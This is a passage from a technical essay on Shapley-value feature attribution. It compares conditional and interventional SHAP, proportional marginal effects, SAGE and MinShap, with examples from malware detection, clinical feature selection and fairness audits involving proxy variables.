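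A Shapley effect is also the covariance between the prediction and the feature's conditional score. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, calculate each input's share of the variance for $f=x_1$ when the two inputs follow a standard normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. The share is $1-\rho^2/2$ for input 1 and $\rho^2/2$ for the unused input 2. The covariance gives the same share for input 2, since its conditional score is $\rho x_2/2$, which has covariance $\rho^2/2$ with $x_1$. At a correlation of 0.9, the unused input's share is about 40%.

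Input 2, which the model does not use, receives credit only when it comes before input 1 in the ordering. It then explains a share $\rho^2$ of the variance because it predicts input 1. When input 1 comes first, input 2 explains nothing more. The Shapley effect averages the two cases.

In an example from Owen and Prieur, one input indicates whether a sea turtle is male and another indicates whether it is bearing eggs, so the two are never both true. Suppose half the turtles are male, a quarter are females with eggs, and a quarter are females without. Suppose also that a model predicts weight from sex alone. Learning that a turtle has eggs reveals that it isn't male, which changes the expected prediction. Conditional Shapley values therefore attribute one sixth of the variance in the predictions to the egg variable, even though the model doesn't use it.

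Owen and Prieur defend this sharing in the extreme case where each of two inputs determines the other. For $f=10^6x_1+x_2$ with $x_1=10^6x_2$, the first term is $10^{12}$ times the second, but each input gets half the variance. They consider this reasonable because $f$ is a function of either input alone.

Iooss and Prieur suggest using Shapley effects to find inputs that a modeller can hold constant, because they take an effect near zero to mean that an input makes no significant contribution through interactions or dependence. The sum of squares supports this, since it includes the total Sobol index with weight $1/d$, so that index is at most $d$ times the Shapley effect. But a large effect doesn't show that the model needs the input.

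### Restoring the zero

*Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) treats the credit given to unused inputs as a flaw, known in sensitivity analysis as "Shapley's joke". It proposes proportional marginal effects, which also divide the whole variance into non-negative shares but give an unused input zero even if it is correlated with inputs the model uses.

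Their method changes both the value of a set and the weights of the orders. The value of a set is the share of the variance that the remaining inputs leave unexplained. An order's weight is inversely proportional to the product of the values of the sets that it builds up, so orders that begin with low-value sets count most. If an input has a total Sobol index close to zero, the orders that start with it dominate, and in those orders it contributes almost nothing. With two inputs the rule simplifies to

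$$\mathrm{PME}_i=\frac{S_i^T}{S_1^T+S_2^T},$$

where $S_i^T$ is the total Sobol index of input $i$. For $f=x_1$ with correlation $\rho$, the indices are $1-\rho^2$ and 0, so input 1 gets everything. The same happens in the nine-cell table, where feature 1 gets 100% and feature 2 gets 0%.

Herin and colleagues prove the general result for the largest set of inputs that one can remove together while the rest still determine the output. Every input in that set gets zero, and every other input gets a positive share. Their definition excludes inputs that are exact functions of the others, so it doesn't cover $X_1=X_2$. In that case, their formula gives each input half for $f=x_1$, as the Shapley effects do.

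They tested the method on a standard nonlinear function of three inputs, adding a fourth that the function ignores but that is correlated with the first. At correlations near 1 or −1, the Shapley effect of the ignored input was about as large as that of the first input. Its proportional marginal effect was zero at every correlation. In a simulated robot arm with eight inputs, all of which affect the output, every input got a positive share under both methods. The smallest share was 5.1% for Shapley effects and 2.4% for proportional marginal effects.

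A positive share still doesn't mean that the column is necessary. Suppose the model is $x_1+10x_2+x_3$, where $x_2$ and $x_3$ are almost perfectly correlated and have the same variance as $x_1$. The Shapley effects of $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both close to 50%, while their proportional marginal effects are about 98% and 1%. Yet one could drop either column with almost no loss, since each predicts the other, and their total Sobol indices are therefore both close to zero.

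Frye, Rowat and Feige propose another approach, asymmetric Shapley values, which use causal knowledge by averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. Suppose that the model reads only $X_1$. If $X_2$ is a copy that $X_1$ produces, then $X_1$ always comes first and $X_2$ scores zero. But if $X_2$ is the cause and $X_1$ the copy, then $X_2$ gets all the credit and $X_1$ scores zero, even though the model uses it. A zero of this kind reflects the assumed causal order as much as the model. Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior knowledge a significant limitation.

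### Copies and proxies in malware detection

Real datasets often contain redundant columns. In *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) examine detectors that classify Windows program files from features such as byte frequencies, text strings and file headers. Packing, which compresses or disguises a program's code, changes many of these features at once.

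They prove three results about conditional scores. If $m$ features each identify the same hidden factor exactly and the model uses only one, all $m$ get an equal share of the credit. More generally, when a model with two features uses only $B$ and ignores $R$, the score of $R$ is

$$\phi_R=\tfrac12\bigl(E[f\mid R=r]-E[f]\bigr).$$

Third, the dataset alone can determine whether an unused feature's conditional Shapley value is positive, negative or zero, even if the model and the file stay the same. For example, suppose a detector outputs 1 for packed files and 0 otherwise, and half the files in a collection are packed. If 80% of the unsigned files are packed, the missing signature scores +0.15 for an unsigned file. If only 20% are packed, it scores −0.15, and if 50% are packed, it scores zero.

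Kumar and colleagues show that adding a copy of one feature can also change the scores of the other features. In the first two-feature example, the scores were 7 and 3. If we treat its expected predictions as conditional ones, adding a copy of feature 2 changes the scores to about 7.33 for feature 1 and 1.33 for each copy. Two auditors who disagree about whether the copy counts as a separate feature would report different scores for the same predictions.

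Mohseni and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they trained detectors with the gradient-boosting libraries LightGBM and XGBoost. On the EMBER-2018 malware dataset, both detectors had an AUC of 0.990, where 1 means perfect separation of malicious from harmless files. They then added exact duplicates of features and measured how much attribution the originals lost. Across 20 pairs of originals and duplicates in the LightGBM test, the originals' total attribution fell from 4.08 to 2.061, a drop of 49.5%, and the duplicates received 2.262. If two copies shared attribution equally, the drop would be 50%. Predictive performance did not change.

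| Detector | Mean drop for the originals | Median drop | Pattern as duplicates increased from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 44.6% | 44.3% | Settled between 40% and 50% |
| XGBoost | 37.9% | 28.9% | Erratic: over 80% for some feature groups, briefly negative for others |

The experiment clearly shows that duplicates can reduce the attribution given to the original features, but it is weaker evidence that features the model never uses receive attribution. Mohseni and colleagues describe the detectors as fixed, yet they explain the results by how the trees split on the duplicates. A tree can split on a duplicate only if the duplicate was available during training, which suggests that the detectors were retrained. The retrained model may use both columns, in which case interventional scores would also divide the attribution between them. Knowing which SHAP estimator was used would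 help settle the matter, but the paper doesn't name it.

The levelling-off for LightGBM supports the same conclusion. With exact conditional scores, each original's share would keep shrinking as its copies accumulate. Mohseni and colleagues suggest that the trees split on only a few of the copies, so the others get little or no credit. In that case, the measured scores reflected which columns the model used more than the information in the data. The proofs, not the experiment, establish that unused features can get conditional credit.

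### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues gave this dispute its usual name by asking whether an explanation should be true to the model or true to the data. Interventional scores are true to the model, and conditional scores are true to the data. Janzing and colleagues favour interventional scores, as do Merrick and Taly, who consider it paradoxical to give a nonzero score to a feature that the model ignores.

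Kumar and colleagues describe the opposing view, which they attribute to Adler and colleagues. On that view, a feature matters if it carries information that the model uses, even when the model gets that information from another column. The standard example is redlining, in which a lender disadvantages ethnic groups by treating their neighbourhoods differently. If a credit model uses the postcode and not the applicant's ethnicity, the interventional score for ethnicity is zero, but the conditional score generally isn't, because ethnicity helps to predict the postcode and therefore the decision.

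The interventional score of zero correctly shows that this program doesn't read ethnicity, and the nonzero conditional score shows that its expected output differs between groups. An auditor looking for an explicit rule needs the interventional version, while one looking for unequal results can learn more from the conditional version. An auditor would be wrong to take the interventional zero as evidence that ethnicity has no connection with the decisions, or the conditional score as evidence that the program reads ethnicity.

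Both versions of Shapley values have practical drawbacks. Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22, because interventional scores rely on inputs unlike the data, while conditional scores require a second model of how the features relate. Mohseni and colleagues conclude that neither version alone is enough to show that a detector has learned genuine malicious behaviour. Even a perfect description of what the detector computes would not always show this.

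### Estimating conditional scores

With $d$ features, exact conditional scores involve $2^d$ different distributions, one for each set of known features, which is 1,048,576 for 20 features. Sarpong and Commey also list having to estimate conditional expectations in many dimensions as the drawback of staying close to the data.

Simply using the rows of the dataset doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each column contains 1,000 different values, as continuous measurements often do. Knowing any one value then identifies the row, and therefore the prediction. By the equal-sharing result for copies, every feature scores

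$$\phi_i(x)=\frac{f(x)-E[f(X)]}{d},$$

including a column of random numbers that the model never reads. To get useful scores, an analyst has to assume that similar rows say something about one another, for example by fitting a smooth distribution. The answer then depends partly on that assumption. An unused feature with a true conditional score of zero can get a nonzero estimate simply because the fitted distribution contains a spurious correlation.

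Errors in estimating the conditional expectations can also produce false zeros. The sum of squares requires all the expectations to come from one joint distribution. If that distribution is wrong, zeros throughout its support still show that the other features determine the prediction there, but the support may not match the real data. If the software approximates each expectation separately, the value functions may not be nested projections, and contributions can again cancel at every data point.

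Path-dependent TreeSHAP has this problem. In the earlier tree for $x_2-x_1/4$, it gave feature 1 a score of zero at all four inputs, although changing feature 1 always changes the prediction. The exact conditional scores for the same eight training rows are small but nonzero, at 1/32 when $x_2=1$ and −1/32 when $x_2=0$. They don't prove on their own that the model uses feature 1, because with the same rows feature 1 also gets conditional scores of ±1/8 for the model $x_2$, which ignores it.

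## What a zero does not say about the outcome

An interventional score of zero at every combination of feature values proves that the model ignores the feature there. Analysts often also draw conclusions about the outcome the model predicts, such as whether a patient falls ill. They may infer that the feature is unrelated to the outcome, that a retrained model wouldn't need it, or that changing it in the world wouldn't affect the outcome. Small examples from Raskutti and colleagues show that none of these conclusions follows.

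A feature can predict the outcome perfectly and still get a zero Shapley attribution. If $X_1=X_2$ in every row and the outcome is $Y=X_2$, the model $f=x_2$ is always right and ignores feature 1, even though feature 1 alone would predict the outcome equally well.

A retrained model may need a feature that the current one ignores. Let $X_1$ be uniform between −1 and 1, and let $X_2$ and the outcome both equal $X_1^2$. The model $f=x_1^2$ ignores feature 2. If an analyst deletes feature 2 and switches to linear regression, the best-fitting line is flat because the parabola is symmetric about zero, so the regression predicts 1/3 for every case. With feature 2, it would predict the outcome exactly.

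Changing an ignored feature can also change the outcome. Suppose a drug prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure. A model that predicts strokes from blood pressure can ignore the dose, even though the dose affects the patient's risk. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* why the interventional version misses such effects. When it sets one feature, it still draws the features that feature influences from their usual distribution, so the score leaves out the indirect effect. The paper's alternative, DAG-SHAP, assigns credit to the arrows of a causal graph that the user has to supply.

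A zero is more informative about the outcome if the model is the best possible predictor. Under squared error, that predictor is the average outcome given all the features. If it ignores a feature, the feature doesn't help predict the average outcome once the others are known. The feature may still affect how widely outcomes vary around that average.

### Ten simulated mechanisms

Raskutti and colleagues built simulations around these distinctions, with ten ways of generating data. Each dataset has six features with a deliberate structure and twelve that are pure noise. They generated seven replicates at each sample size (50, 500 and 5,000 rows). They gave the true function to methods that explain a fixed prediction function, so that errors in fitting a model would not affect the comparison.

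These simulations did not include ordinary SHAP values, but some of the interventional results follow from the formula. The true function does not use any of the features in this table, so they would all have interventional values of zero.

| Feature | Related to the outcome on its own? | Useful once the other features are known? | Does changing it change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy copy of a relevant feature | Yes | No | No |
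| Early link in a causal chain | Yes | No | Yes |
| Noisy square of a relevant feature | Yes | Only to a linear model | No |
| Feature that affects only the spread of outcomes | Yes | Not for predicting the average | Yes |

For each method, Raskutti and colleagues measured the share of total importance given to features that are irrelevant under a given definition. How well a method did depended on the definition. Correlation, for example, gave high scores to the noisy copies, which is correct if relevant features only have to be related to the outcome, but not if they have to add information beyond the other features.

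Another comparison of methods used 461 breast tumours and a random forest that predicts the tumour type from 300 molecular features. The forest's average prediction hardly changed as the value of one microRNA varied. But the lasso and knockoffs (a method that compares each feature with a synthetic imitation) both gave that microRNA high importance after accounting for the other features. A researcher who looked only at the forest's average response could have missed a molecule that carries information about the tumour type.

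### SAGE and causal chains

One way to bring the outcome into the calculation is to score features by how much they reduce prediction error. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, call their version SAGE, for Shapley Additive Global importancE. The value of a set $S$ is

$$v(S)=E\bigl[\ell(E[f(X)],Y)\bigr]-E\bigl[\ell(E[f(X)\mid X_S],Y)\bigr],$$

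where $\ell$ is the error of a prediction, such as its squared difference from the outcome. The first term is the error from always predicting the average, and the second is the error when the model knows only the features in $S$. The Shapley formula then divides the total reduction in error among the features.

Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, work through the chain $X_1\to X_2\to X_3\to Y$, in which $X_1$ has variance 1 and each later variable equals the previous one plus independent noise of variance 1. The best model is $f=x_3$, and the features reduce the squared error as follows.

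| Order of revealing | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average (SAGE score) | 1/3 | 5/6 | 11/6 |

Once $X_3$ is known, the earlier features in the chain add nothing. They still get credit from the orderings in which they come before $X_3$, much as conditional scores credit features that the model never uses. In the simulations, with two chains of three features each, SAGE was worse than every other method at separating the last feature in each chain from the earlier ones.

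Whether sharing credit with a proxy is a fault depends on the question. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026) argue in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* that it is not an error. In their example, $Z$ and $W$ are independent standard normal variables, $Q$ is a proxy for $Z$, and the outcome is $ZW$ plus noise. The best model is $f=zw$, which ignores $Q$. If $Q$ has a correlation of 0.6 with $Z$, the measures are as follows:

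| Measure | $Z$ | $W$ | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model use it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reduction in squared error from this feature alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Further reduction once the other two are known | 0.64 | 1 | 0 |
| SAGE score | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.06 |

$Q$ helps in only one of the six orders, the one where it comes after $W$ and before $Z$. This matters if $Z$ is expensive to measure, but it is no reason to keep $Q$ alongside $Z$.

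The algorithm that Covert and colleagues provide can give a different answer from the definition. It uses the interventional rule instead of the conditional one, so $X_1$ and $X_2$ in the chain would score zero.

A feature can have a SAGE score of zero even though it affects both the outcome and the model's prediction. Suppose two independent features have mean 0 and variance 1, the outcome is $x_1+x_2$, and a badly fitted model predicts $x_1+2x_2$. Without feature 2, the prediction leaves out $x_2$, and with feature 2, it overshoots by $x_2$. Both errors have a mean square of 1, so feature 2 scores zero. Covert and colleagues show that SAGE scores can't be negative when the model is optimal, which rules out this kind of cancellation, but trained models are rarely optimal.

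### Taking the smallest contribution

Zheng and Raskutti's method, MinShap, replaces the average in the Shapley formula with the minimum. In the chain, the smallest contributions of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are 0, 0 and 1, so MinShap keeps only $X_3$, the last feature in the chain.

This works if a feature that adds nothing to some set of features also adds nothing to any larger set, a condition called null monotonicity. A MinShap score of zero then means the feature is redundant given all the others. The condition is plausible when each useful feature has some predictive value of its own, but it can fail when features interact. In the $ZW$ example, neither $Z$ nor $W$ reduces the error on its own, so the smallest contribution of each is zero. MinShap would discard all three features, including the two that determine the predictable part of the outcome.

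The same thing happened in two of the ten simulated mechanisms, where the outcome depends only on interactions between pairs of features. MinShap gave every feature a score of zero, although six of them affected the outcome.

MinShap also scored every feature zero in the datasets with noisy copies, for a different reason. A feature with a close copy adds little once the copy is known, and taking the smallest of many noisy estimates pushes that small value down to zero. On the breast tumour data, where the typical feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match, MinShap scored all 300 features zero.

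### Choosing features in published research

Bhattacharjee and colleagues list ten scientific studies that rely on average absolute SHAP values. Bernard and colleagues (2023) predicted physiological age from 48 routine medical measurements and used the scores to pick the top 20. Wang and colleagues (2022) chose four of 32 features of wastewater treatment for closer study. Rane and colleagues (2022) predicted alcohol misuse from brain images and classed a feature as most significant if its score was at least twice the average. That threshold can miss a useful measurement whose score is split between two identical columns.

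Most of these studies use the ranking to decide which features to interpret, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that scientists are careful about deleting features. Some clinical studies do delete them. *A leakage-controlled and SHAP driven machine learning framework for paediatric respiratory disease* describes keeping the top 100 of 1,092 features, which had 76% of the total SHAP importance. The 992 deleted features had the other 24%.

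Several recent studies retrained models on fewer features and measured their performance. In *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning–based model*, Gao, Gu and colleagues (2026) predicted drug-resistant infections among 2,195 intensive-care patients. Their best model had an AUC of 0.867 with 19 features, and versions with only the top ten or five did about as well.

In *Feature Reduction in Random Forests with SHAP-Based Importance Scores*, Plechta used a variant of SHAP that scores changes in accuracy and removed low-scoring features step by step. *In Silico tool for predicting, designing and scanning IL-2 inducing peptides* reports a similar test on short proteins that trigger an immune signal.

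| Prediction task | Features kept | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing defects (Plechta) | 16, 4, 3, 2 | Accuracy 95.8%, 95.7%, 92.9%, 83.0% |
| Company bankruptcy (Plechta) | 95, 6, 1 | Accuracy 96.7%, 97.0%, 96.5% |
| Immune-signalling peptides | 200, 100, 10 | AUC 0.81, 0.78, 0.71 |

The bankruptcy result is weaker evidence than it looks, because about 97% of the companies in that dataset stayed solvent and a model that always predicted "solvent" would be about as accurate. The defect data are more informative. Twelve of the 16 features were dispensable, but removing two more lowered accuracy by almost 13 percentage points.

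The effect of dropping features also depends on the kind of model. *Early Type 2 diabetes risk prediction using explainable machine learning* describes retraining five classifiers on the ten features with the highest SHAP scores. Four improved, while the accuracy of the fifth, a neural network, fell by 1.92%.

These experiments test whether the remaining features are enough for a new model. They don't test whether the old model ignored the deleted features, because a retrained model can get the same information from correlated columns. Shuffling the columns before computing the scores wouldn't show whether a new model needs a feature either, because those scores would still describe the old model.

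Good performance after deletion is also weak evidence for the ranking unless a random selection of features does worse. *SelectArena* (Schäfer, Matus and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for 14 selection methods on 71 real datasets, but none of the methods uses SHAP.

The rule for when to stop removing variables also matters. *A machine learning-based model for assessing community-acquired pneumonia severity* describes reducing 24 blood-test variables to the smallest set whose AUC was not significantly lower than the full model's. With few patients, a real loss of accuracy can easily fail to reach significance.

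### Protected attributes and proxies

As in the redlining example, a protected attribute can have an interventional score of zero while the model discriminates through other columns.

Suppose a bank's past credit scores gave men 50 points more than otherwise identical women. There are equal numbers of men and women, and 90% of men have one occupation code while 90% of women have the other. A model trained on both sex and occupation code would add 50 points for men and give the code no weight. If the bank deletes sex and retrains, the best model adds 40 points for the code typical of men. Men then score 32 points more than women on average, so almost two-thirds of the gap remains even though the model no longer uses sex.

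Outcomes can depend on what a model predicts as well as on its inputs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines software that selected American patients for extra care. The software did not use race, but it ranked patients by their predicted medical costs, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same risk score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

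Raskutti and colleagues describe common definitions of fairness as different ways for a protected attribute to be irrelevant. Demographic parity requires predictions to be independent of the attribute, which the 32-point gap violates. Equalized odds requires predictions to be independent of the attribute among people with the same true outcome. Counterfactual fairness requires predictions to stay the same if the attribute were different, including any effects on other features. In the bank example, whether this holds depends on whether a person's sex influences their occupation. An interventional score of zero everywhere shows only that the model ignores the attribute, which Raskutti and colleagues connect with individual fairness, and does not establish any of these three definitions.

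Searching for proxies one column at a time can also miss them. Raskutti and colleagues define a proxy as a feature that adds information about the protected attribute once the other features are known. If the bank stored the occupation code twice, neither copy would add information once the other was known, so the test would flag neither. An auditor can avoid this by checking how well all the inputs together predict the attribute. The auditor can also compare the model's predictions across groups directly, which requires data on the attribute but no Shapley values.
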